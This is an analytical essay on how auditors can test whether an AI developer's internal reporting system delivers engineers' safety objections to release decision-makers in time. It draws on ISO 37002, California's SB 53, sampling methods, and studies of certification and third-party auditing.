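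An access log can show that an executive opened a document, but not that they read the concern raised on page 40. A reply in the executive's own words that addresses the reasoning behind the concern is much better evidence that they read it. If there is no such reply, the auditor can ask the executive to explain the concern without looking at the file, but an executive who can't do so after six months may just have forgotten it.

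The answer has to go back to the engineer because he is the person most likely to notice if it addresses a different question from the one he raised, such as whether the testers followed their plan. The auditor should also record when the engineer received it, because he could still have corrected the mistake if it came before the release.

The decision-maker can pass this test without agreeing with the concern. An executive passes, for example, by reading the engineer's argument, replying that the threshold applies to the average over all twelve tasks, and going ahead with the release. If the executive delays the release for a marketing reason without having seen the concern, the executive fails, even though the engineer got the extra time he wanted.

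### What ISO 37002 offers

The introduction to ISO 37002 lists the "proper and timely" handling of reports among the system's intended outcomes. The clauses an auditor could use to check whether a concern reached the decision-maker are 5.1.1 on the governing body, 9.1.2 on indicators, 9.2 on internal audit and 9.3 on management review.

According to Speeki's summary of clause 5.1.1, the governing body should monitor management against the objectives it has set for the whistleblowing system, make sure the system has adequate resources, and oversee how management implements and improves it. Speeki says the standard also expects the head of the whistleblowing function to have direct, unrestricted access to the board. That access could let a concern reach the board even if an executive ignores it. But the head of the function would have to recognize that an argument about sample size is worth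 the board's time, and at most developers the board doesn't approve releases.

The indicators in clause 9.1.2 cover more than response times. Speeki's list includes the number of reports by channel and department; the shares that handlers escalate to investigation, that investigators uphold, and that lead to corrective action; what happened to the jobs of the people who reported; and whether staff trust the system. None of them measures whether anyone with authority over the disputed decision saw the report. The share escalated to investigation counts concerns that reached an investigator, who is not necessarily the person who decides.

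The list isn't exhaustive, so a developer could follow the standard and still add an indicator for the share of technical concerns that pass the five tests. Speeki's *Does your whistleblowing programme actually work?* leaves each company to decide what to measure, who measures it, how and when, but says the measurements usually include the number of reports and the time it takes to review them.

Clause 9.2 covers internal audits of the whistleblowing system at planned intervals, which ISO's definition allows an outside party to carry out on the organization's behalf. The auditor could trace concerns to the decision-maker, or could just check that every case file is complete. Clause 9.3 covers the management review, where, according to Speeki, managers should use the indicators to make decisions about resources, processes, communication and training. These decisions are about the whistleblowing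 system. Even if the executives at the review also approve releases, they may discuss only how quickly the company closes its cases.

### How a board can review the system without reading a concern

Suppose a developer's board receives a summary of the year's technical safety concerns. The company received 14, acknowledged all of them within three working days, closed all of them within 30 days and found no misconduct. The directors discuss the figures and ask management to close concerns within 25 days instead, but no director or executive has read any of the concerns. The board has still reviewed information at a planned interval, compared it with an objective and improved the system.

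The summary describes the reports as a group, but a release decision is about one model on one day. If the engineer's objection is the fourteenth, it raises the total from 13 to 14 and changes nothing else on the page. It enters the figures on closed cases only after the handlers have reached a conclusion, so the board sees that conclusion without the engineer's argument. Case software calculates all these figures from fields in the file, such as the closing date, so they can be accurate even if the release papers never mentioned the engineer.

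Totals are useful for showing patterns that no single concern would show, for example if 11 of the 14 concerns were about the same evaluation team. A board that wants more detail can ask for a list it could read in a few minutes, with one line per concern giving the disputed claim, the decision it affects, the date the decision-maker received the concern, and the answer.

### California's monthly and quarterly duties

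California's SB 53 requires a large developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which certain staff can disclose information anonymously (Labor Code section 1107.1, reproduced by FindLaw). Every month, the developer must tell the person who made the disclosure how its investigation stands and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. Statistics alone probably wouldn't satisfy that wording, though the statute doesn't specify whether a summary of each disclosure would.

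According to METR, the law's stricter duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The process is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably qualifies because he tests for dangerous capabilities, but a product manager who spotted the same mistake might not. According to a California Legislature analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A company can let more people use its process. For example, AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict which employees can use its anonymous channel for these concerns.

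The law is also narrow about subject matter. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a violation of the state's frontier AI rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. In the definitions, also on FindLaw, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

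- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can get elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

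If the twelve tasks are steps in making a biological weapon, the engineer can argue that his concern qualifies. But he claims that nobody knows whether the model can do them, and a handler might reply that this uncertainty isn't a specific danger. He would have a stronger case if the safety framework said how much evidence a threshold claim needs and the testers had gathered less, because the law requires a large developer to follow its own framework.

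For concerns that do qualify, the quarterly duty does well on two of the tests. The officers and directors will usually include the executives who approve releases, and they should get the disclosure itself. But the statute doesn't require any of them to answer it. The person who raised the concern gets a monthly update, but a truthful "we are still investigating" would be enough.

Quarterly sharing is too slow for most releases. The engineer raised his concern nine days ahead, and if the quarterly report goes out on an unrelated date, it has about a 10% chance (9 out of 91) of falling within those nine days. For an even chance, he would have had to raise it about 46 days ahead. Quarterly sharing is soon enough for decisions that stay open, such as whether to keep offering a model or how many attempts next year's tests should use. It is also only the legal minimum, and AIWI noted that OpenAI's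 policy doesn't explicitly promise to meet it. A developer can pass on a concern the day it is raised, and should do so if the concern bears on a release.

One exception in the statute could keep a concern from reaching the person who decides. If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the concern with that person. This makes sense when somebody accuses the chief executive of fraud. But if the chief executive approves the release, and a researcher writes that he "knowingly misread" a test, the company doesn't have to show him an argument he needs to consider. It could still send him the technical part without the accusation, or let the board decide on the release.

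SB 53 also protects covered employees who skip the internal process. They can go to a person with authority over them, which would include the chief executive, or to another covered employee with authority to correct the problem. For this protection they need "reasonable cause" for their belief, a stricter standard than the good faith the internal process requires. The company's log of concerns may contain no record of an email sent straight to the person who decides.

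### Forward from the log

A forward trace starts with a logged concern and follows it towards the decision. For each concern, the auditor

1. reads the author's original message and notes the disputed claim, the reason and the consequence;
2. finds out which decision it affects, when the company made that decision and who had authority over it;
3. lists every handover, with the date, the sender, the recipient and the wording;
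4. looks for the concern in the papers as they stood when the decision-maker decided;
5. interviews the decision-maker and the author, separately.

The auditor should check the edit history of the release papers, because somebody could add an objection to the folder after the launch, even with good intentions. The auditor should also include log entries that handlers labelled "question", "feedback" or "out of scope", since a technical concern can easily end up under any of these.

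The auditor stops each trace at the first test the concern fails and records where that happened. If most concerns get no further than the compliance team, teaching executives to write better answers won't help.

### Backward from a release

A forward trace can't find a concern that nobody logged. According to a note in clause 9.1.2 of ISO 37002, quoted by Speeki, an absence of reports "should lead to questions about the system's effectiveness", which gives the auditor a reason to look for unlogged concerns. The same reasoning applies to a log that contains a few reports but seems short for a company with hundreds of researchers.

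A backward trace starts with the releases. The auditor takes them from the deployment log rather than the approval files, since the most worrying release may have no approval file. For each release, the auditor searches review tickets, team chat channels, meeting notes and comments on draft test reports for objections made between the first test plan and a month after launch. They also interview the people who ran the tests, including any who have since left. "What did you disagree with, and whom did you tell?" is a better question than "Did you raise a concern?", because many people wouldn't describe a comment in a shared document as a concern.

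Safety staff write thousands of comments, so the auditor needs a rule for which ones count as concerns. One workable rule is to count a reasoned objection that affects the decision and that its author raised with at least one other person, unless they resolved it immediately. Two people should apply the rule separately to the same batch of comments, and if they often disagree, the rule is too vague. The auditor also has to apply the rule to the log, or the concerns found in the comments won't be comparable with those in the log.

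An unlogged concern may still have reached the person who decides. If the engineer put his calculation in the margin of the release document and the chief executive answered him there, the concern passed all five tests without a case file. The auditor therefore traces concerns from the backward search the same way as logged ones.

Searching staff messages can frighten people. OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni in 2026 after a leak investigation, and their former colleagues could easily mistake an auditor's search for another one. The auditor should do the search without the security team, keep to work channels about the release, ask before reading private messages, and get the company's written promise not to use the results to discipline anyone for having objected.

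### Records the auditor can't get

A handler may have removed the engineer's name from the release papers to protect him, which makes them harder to match to his file. Putting the same case number on both solves this. If a concern was raised anonymously, the handler can use the anonymous channel to ask its author whether the summary was accurate and whether the answer arrived. If there is no way to contact the author, the auditor can still compare the texts but can't get answers to those questions.

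Lawyers may refuse to release some records. In US law, legal privilege generally protects communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out the company claiming privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. Privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as how many attempts the testers made. A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the engineer's argument and the executive's answer with the release papers and putting legal advice in a separate file.

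A company worried about trade secrets can let the auditor read the papers on its premises without copying them. According to METR, Illinois will let developers set such conditions for the audits that SB 315 requires. If the company still withholds a record, the auditor shouldn't assume that the concern reached the person who decides. Suppose the company refuses to show the release papers for 2 of 14 concerns, and the auditor finds that 4 of the other 12 reached that person. The auditor can report only that between 4 and 6 of the 14 did.

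Staff raise many concerns in conversation. An executive may truthfully say that the engineer stopped her in the corridor the day before the release and that she thought about what he said. The auditor should ask each of them, before they can compare notes, when they spoke and what the argument was. If both mention five attempts and a missed ability, and calendar records show they were in the same building that day, the auditor can reasonably accept that the concern arrived in time and intact. If she remembers only that he was "a bit worried about testing", it didn't arrive intact. A two-line message from her afterwards ("You think five attempts are too few. I'm going ahead because the threshold is an average.") would have shown that she understood the concern and given him an answer.

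If a company's chat system deletes messages after 90 days, an auditor who comes at the end of the year can search only the last quarter's messages. So the company needs to start keeping messages about a release when testing begins.

### Fourteen concerns at an invented developer

The developer whose board saw the flattering summary now hires an auditor, who traces all 14 of its logged technical concerns forward.

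| | Concerns remaining | Share of the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| In the log, with acknowledgement and closure on time | 14 | 100% |
| Reached the right person | 9 | 64% |
| Reached them in time | 6 | 43% |
| Arrived intact | 5 | 36% |
| Got an answer with reasons, which went back to the author | 4 | 29% |

The log's 100% success rate and the trace's 29% are both accurate. Of the ten concerns that failed, five never reached the right person, three reached them too late, and two failed because of a poor summary or a missing answer. A rule that every open concern goes into the release papers could have helped with the first eight.

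The auditor then searches backward from the year's releases and finds 20 concerns, of which seven are in the log and 13 never entered it. Adding those 13 to the 14 from the log gives 27 different concerns.

There are probably other concerns that neither list contains, and the overlap between the lists can be used to estimate the total. The log held 7 of the 20 concerns that the search found, or 35%. If those 20 are typical, the log holds about 35% of all concerns staff raised, so the total is about 40 (14 × 20 / 7). Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

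The estimate depends heavily on correct matching. If the auditor doesn't recognize that "concern about test quality" in the log is the same objection as a long comment on a test report, the overlap falls from 7 to 6 and the estimate rises to 47. With an overlap of 8, the estimate would be 35.

Even with perfect matching, the estimate of 40 is probably too low, because the two lists aren't independent. A concern from a persistent engineer who writes everything down is likely to be in both the log and the review comments, while a remark that a new employee makes once in a meeting is likely to be in neither. The search therefore finds too many concerns that are already in the log, which makes the log look more complete than it is.

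Suppose staff raised 52 concerns, 20 of them prominent and 32 quiet. The log has 10 of the prominent ones and 4 of the quiet ones, and the search finds 12 of the prominent ones and 8 of the quiet ones. If the log and the search are independent within each group, we would expect them to share 6 prominent concerns (half of 12) and 1 quiet one (an eighth of 8). The auditor would get the same figures as in the example, with 14 concerns in the log, 20 in the search and 7 in both, and would estimate a total of 40 when the true number was 52. The log would then hold 27% of the concerns, not the estimated 35%.

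The estimate could also be too high. If people who use the confidential channel deliberately keep their objections out of shared documents, the overlap will be too small. The interviews should show whether many people do this. Neither list can include objections that people kept to themselves.

The 13 unlogged concerns need tracing as well. Suppose 8 of them pass all five tests. Then 12 of the 27 known concerns passed, or 44%. Ordinary discussion worked better than the formal channel, though part of the difference may come from the method, since a search that starts from releases will more easily find concerns that got close to the decision. Still, the developer would have good reason to repair the channel before requiring every objection to go through it.

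Small numbers also limit what a good result can show. Suppose an auditor at another company traces 14 concerns and all of them pass. This shows that the company handled those 14 correctly, but it is weaker evidence of how reliable the process is and how it will handle next year's concerns. A process that fails 19% of the time would still handle 14 concerns in a row correctly about once in twenty (0.81 to the 14th power). So after 14 passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 5%, the company would need 59 concerns in a row without a failure, which would take more than four years at 14 a year. If the auditor also traced 13 unlogged concerns each year and those passed too, it would take a little over two years.

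## What a finding of conformity can and cannot show

If an auditor examines a developer's reporting system against agreed criteria and finds no nonconformities, the developer has done what it promised. The finding does not show whether the system makes it less likely that a sound objection gets lost before a bad release, which is what someone deciding whether to trust the developer's next model wants to know. Nobody can count such failures at AI developers, because they are rare and mostly hidden. But researchers have compared conformity with results in other fields, where results such as workplace injuries and factory pollution are easier to count.

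### Injuries at certified workplaces

The most encouraging evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, the occupational health and safety management standard that preceded ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 requires certain processes and procedures but sets no limit on injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined US government injury data for individual workplaces with records of about 1,300 certifications from 1995 to 2016.

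Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones that didn't, a selection effect. To estimate the effect of certification itself, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases involving a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

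A hypothetical example shows why the two effects need separating. Suppose uncertified workplaces average 10 injuries a year, and those about to seek certification average 8. Certification then cuts injuries at the second group by 20%, to 6.4. A customer who chooses certified suppliers gets workplaces with 36% fewer injuries than uncertified ones. But a manager who seeks certification to reduce injuries should expect a 20% reduction, not 36%, because more than half of the gap existed before certification.

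Matching can't remove every other explanation, such as a factory hiring a good safety manager who both cuts injuries and applies for the certificate. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. Across 5,147 Spanish firms, certification to OHSAS 18001 was only loosely related to accident rates, and it was more common in sectors with worse records. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, presents the American results as applicable to safety management systems "across the board", but a study of one standard in one country can't support a claim that broad.

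The American study is still a good reason not to dismiss conformity as paperwork, but its findings transfer poorly to ISO 37002. A factory has injuries every year, so its managers can see whether their processes work and change them. An AI developer could ignore staff objections for years without releasing anything that does visible harm, so its managers could not tell from its results that their process was failing.

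### Certificates without daily practice

A facility-level study of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found that certified facilities did not perform significantly better overall than uncertified ones. Among the certified facilities, those that implemented the standard well did better than their uncertified counterparts, but those that implemented it poorly did not. Some companies want the certificate mainly to look responsible, and they can do so without changing much about how people work.

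Scandals at certified companies are weaker evidence than they appear. South Korea's competition regulator fined JW Pharmaceutical 29.8 billion won for giving rebates to 1,500 hospitals and clinics, according to Asia Economy's *'1 Million Won Prescription with 1 Million Won Payment'*. From 2014 to 2018, the company's headquarters ran a "promotion plan" to increase prescriptions of 18 products. Asia Economy's *'JW Jungwoo Hit with Record-High Rebate Fine'* reported that the regulator called the fine its highest ever in a pharmaceutical rebate case and that the company said it would go to court.

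According to Lee's *JW Jungwoo Pharmaceutical Obtains International Standard Compliance Management System 'ISO37301' Certification*, JW also obtained certification to ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, before 2020. Korea Biomedical Review lists it in the first group of Korean drug companies to adopt the standard, and the third group started in October 2018. But ISO published ISO 37001 in October 2016, so the certificate could have overlapped with little more than the last two years of the plan, and perhaps with none of it. The case therefore doesn't prove that certification auditors missed ongoing bribery. Readers of any certificate should check which period it covers, because an AI developer certified in June may have ignored an objection in March.

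### How a weak objective passes

The nearest evidence on whistleblowing systems is about how much people use them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyses nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies, obtained from a vendor of such systems. In their own summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch argue that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems, and indicate that management is trying to deal with problems before they become lawsuits. On the website of NAVEX, the vendor whose system Anthropic uses, they add that companies with more active systems have less legal exposure and are typically more profitable.

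That study predates ISO 37002, so it doesn't test the standard. It also can't establish causation, since a well-run company may attract reports and avoid lawsuits for the same reasons. The reports it covers concern matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. A company could handle those very well and still lose track of an objection to a safety test.

Compliance officers told the two researchers that many executive teams had a stated "goal" of zero reports. This may be more useful to an auditor than the correlations. As the NAVEX article points out, that goal isn't hard to achieve if employees don't know about the reporting system or aren't comfortable using it.

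Suppose a company with that goal asks for a management-system audit. It has a documented objective and an indicator for it, which reads zero. Managers reviewed the figure in March and saw nothing to correct. An auditor who checks whether the company sets objectives, measures them and reviews the results will find genuine records showing that it does all three. The auditor is comparing the company with its own process, and that process doesn't require anyone to ask whether the objective was worth meeting.

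An AI developer could do this with an objective that sounds much better, such as "no safety concern is open on release day". The indicator would read 100% whether handlers got every concern answered or closed every file the evening before.

### Whether clauses 9 and 10 close the gap

A defender of ISO 37002 would reply that this criticism distorts the standard. Clauses 9 and 10 cover measuring performance and correcting failures, and the note that an absence of reports should lead to questions is hard to reconcile with a goal of zero reports.

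ISO 37002 can help a conscientious developer handle safety concerns better. If the developer plans for every objection to a release to reach the people who approve it a day before they decide, clause 9 gives it reason to measure whether that happens, and clause 10 gives it reason to fix the failures. But the developer chooses its own objectives, and if it plans only to close every case within 30 days, the same clauses will make it better at closing cases on time.

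Corrective action also does not help if an objection stopped with the compliance team and no criterion required it to go further. The managers who review the system may be the ones whose release the objection would have delayed, in which case they would have little reason to add that criterion.

An auditor can assess the developer's indicators before looking at any results. They can imagine that every objection last year reached the executives a week too late, and ask which figures would have changed. The number of reports wouldn't have, nor would the time taken to acknowledge or close them. If none of the other indicators would have changed either, the developer's monitoring can't detect this failure, however carefully it is done.

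### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even good criteria depend on an auditor who reports what they find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with environmental audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an audit firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. Yet plants paid around 24,000 rupees for an audit, which in most cases was less than the cost of proper measurements. The researchers infer that auditors often didn't take complete readings.

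With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly put half of the plants in each region under a new arrangement with four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor got a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
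- An independent agency remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings were.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new one. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the problem wasn't just a few dishonest firms. In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

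Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It doesn't prove that someone other than the audited company should pay the auditor, because the surprise checks may have produced most of the effect.

AI evaluators are in a similar position to the auditors in Gujarat. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that evaluators generally depend on philanthropy and payments from developers for funding, and may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. That pressure applies even to an evaluator who takes no money from developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and developers. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist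 Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the problem is partly money.

A developer could copy parts of the Gujarat arrangement before any law requires it. The board's safety committee could choose the auditor, agree a fixed fee for several years and promise not to end the contract over a bad result. A second auditor could then retrace a random fifth of the concerns without notice. If the first auditor had wrongly passed ten concerns, the second would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), but only a 36% chance if there were two. Rechecking a concern is harder than remeasuring a smokestack's emissions, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a summary kept the engineer's argument. Both would need to write down their reasons so that someone else could compare them.

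### Three conclusions an auditor could sign

"The reporting system is effective" is a sentence an auditor should avoid, because nobody can tell what evidence would support it. It is better to sign a narrower statement. The weakest useful one is about design:

> If staff followed the developer's written procedures as they stood on 1 March 2027, every technical safety concern about a release would reach the people who approve that release before they made their decision. We did not test whether staff follow the procedures.

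For this, the auditor needs the reporting policy, the safety framework, the release procedure and the written delegations of authority, plus interviews with the people those documents name. The work might take a few weeks. The auditor can take an invented concern, such as the engineer's complaint about five attempts per task, and trace it through the documents to see whether any step leaves nobody responsible for it. A developer can fail at this stage. For example, if its policy lets the compliance team decide whether to pass an objection on, the first sentence is false. But a pass doesn't show that anyone has ever used the procedures.

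A stronger statement is about operation over a period:

> From March 2027 to February 2028, the developer followed these procedures in all 51 cases we drew at random from the 200 concerns in its register.

Now the auditor needs the whole register to sample from, the original messages, timestamps and edit histories, the release calendar, and interviews with the handlers and the people who raised the concerns. The statement doesn't cover objections that never entered the register or show that the executives understood what they received. If the procedure tells handlers to forward a summary, a handler who forwards "comments on sample size" has followed it.

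The strongest of the three is about the concerns themselves:

> We chose six of the developer's 15 releases that year and found 31 technical safety concerns about them, 22 in the register and nine elsewhere. In 28 cases, everyone who approved the release had the full argument at least one working day before deciding, and the person who raised the concern received a reasoned answer. In the other three cases, the approvers first saw the concern after the release.

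To write this conclusion, the auditor has to trace concerns forward from the register and backward from the releases, and needs access to the release papers, work messages and the people involved. If the developer withholds any of this, the auditor should say so in the conclusion and leave the affected concerns out of the 28.

Even this doesn't support the claim that the six releases were safe, because an executive can give a reasoned answer that is wrong. It also doesn't cover the other nine releases, or objections that the auditor didn't find.

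The third conclusion doesn't establish the first two, either. A developer with no written procedures could do well on the third for a year because its engineers are persistent and its chief executive is approachable, then do badly once one of them leaves. Anyone who wants to know about next year's releases also needs evidence on design and operation.

All three conclusions go out of date. If the developer moves release approval from the executive team to the head of product, a finding about how concerns reached the executives no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. They also suggest examining governance once or twice a year and having releases trigger their own reviews. On that schedule, an annual audit suits the first two conclusions, and the third should be reviewed at each major release.

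### Assurance levels proposed for AI developers

Audits of AI developers don't yet follow a common scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the lack of standardised external audits as one reason outside checks on developers' safety frameworks remain limited. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditor can see and how much the auditor accepts without checking. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the three conclusions.

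| Level | Duration | Access to how the company is run | Conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organization chart, written statements, selected documents, interviews with key staff | Design |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, release checklists, interviews across departments | Operation, in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Arrival of concerns, including ones nobody logged |
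| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams with full access and unannounced inspections | The same, even if the company tries to deceive the auditors |

An auditor could reach the third conclusion for a few releases at AAL-2 if the developer also gave the auditor access to the work messages about those releases. The proposal described AAL-1 as already achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By a rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. These figures are for audits that also test the models, so an audit of the reporting system alone should cost less.

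The lead author's institute, AVERI, exists to promote such audits. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These interests are a reason to seek cost estimates from other sources, but they don't make the levels less useful.

A high assurance level means that the auditor has good grounds for a conclusion, whatever the conclusion is about. An auditor with AAL-3 access could be almost certain that a developer's procedures are well designed, and a reader would still not know whether anyone follows them. Readers should therefore check what an audit concludes before giving weight to its level.

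The White House accord of September 2026 asks for something like the second conclusion. It calls for an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls are operating as intended, but it doesn't say who will do the assessment or set detailed standards for what to test, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. An auditor working to the accord might never look for a control for staff objections if the company has none.

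*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, another proposal from January 2026, has two rules worth borrowing. It reserves its lowest rating for audits in which the auditor got inadequate access, and it sets the overall rating by the weakest stage. Under the second rule, a developer that acknowledges every concern within a day but loses half of them before the executives decide would be rated on the losses, which an average across stages would partly hide.

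An audit that starts from staff objections cannot find a fault that nobody noticed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. If fewer people understand the work, fewer will object to it, and the developer could pass every trace while the number of concerns falls towards zero.

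Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates to ISO/IEC 42001 that cover model development. According to Bodkin and colleagues, audits against that standard check whether management processes exist, not what the staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. An auditor could also ask the person who approves a release to explain the most serious open objection before signing.
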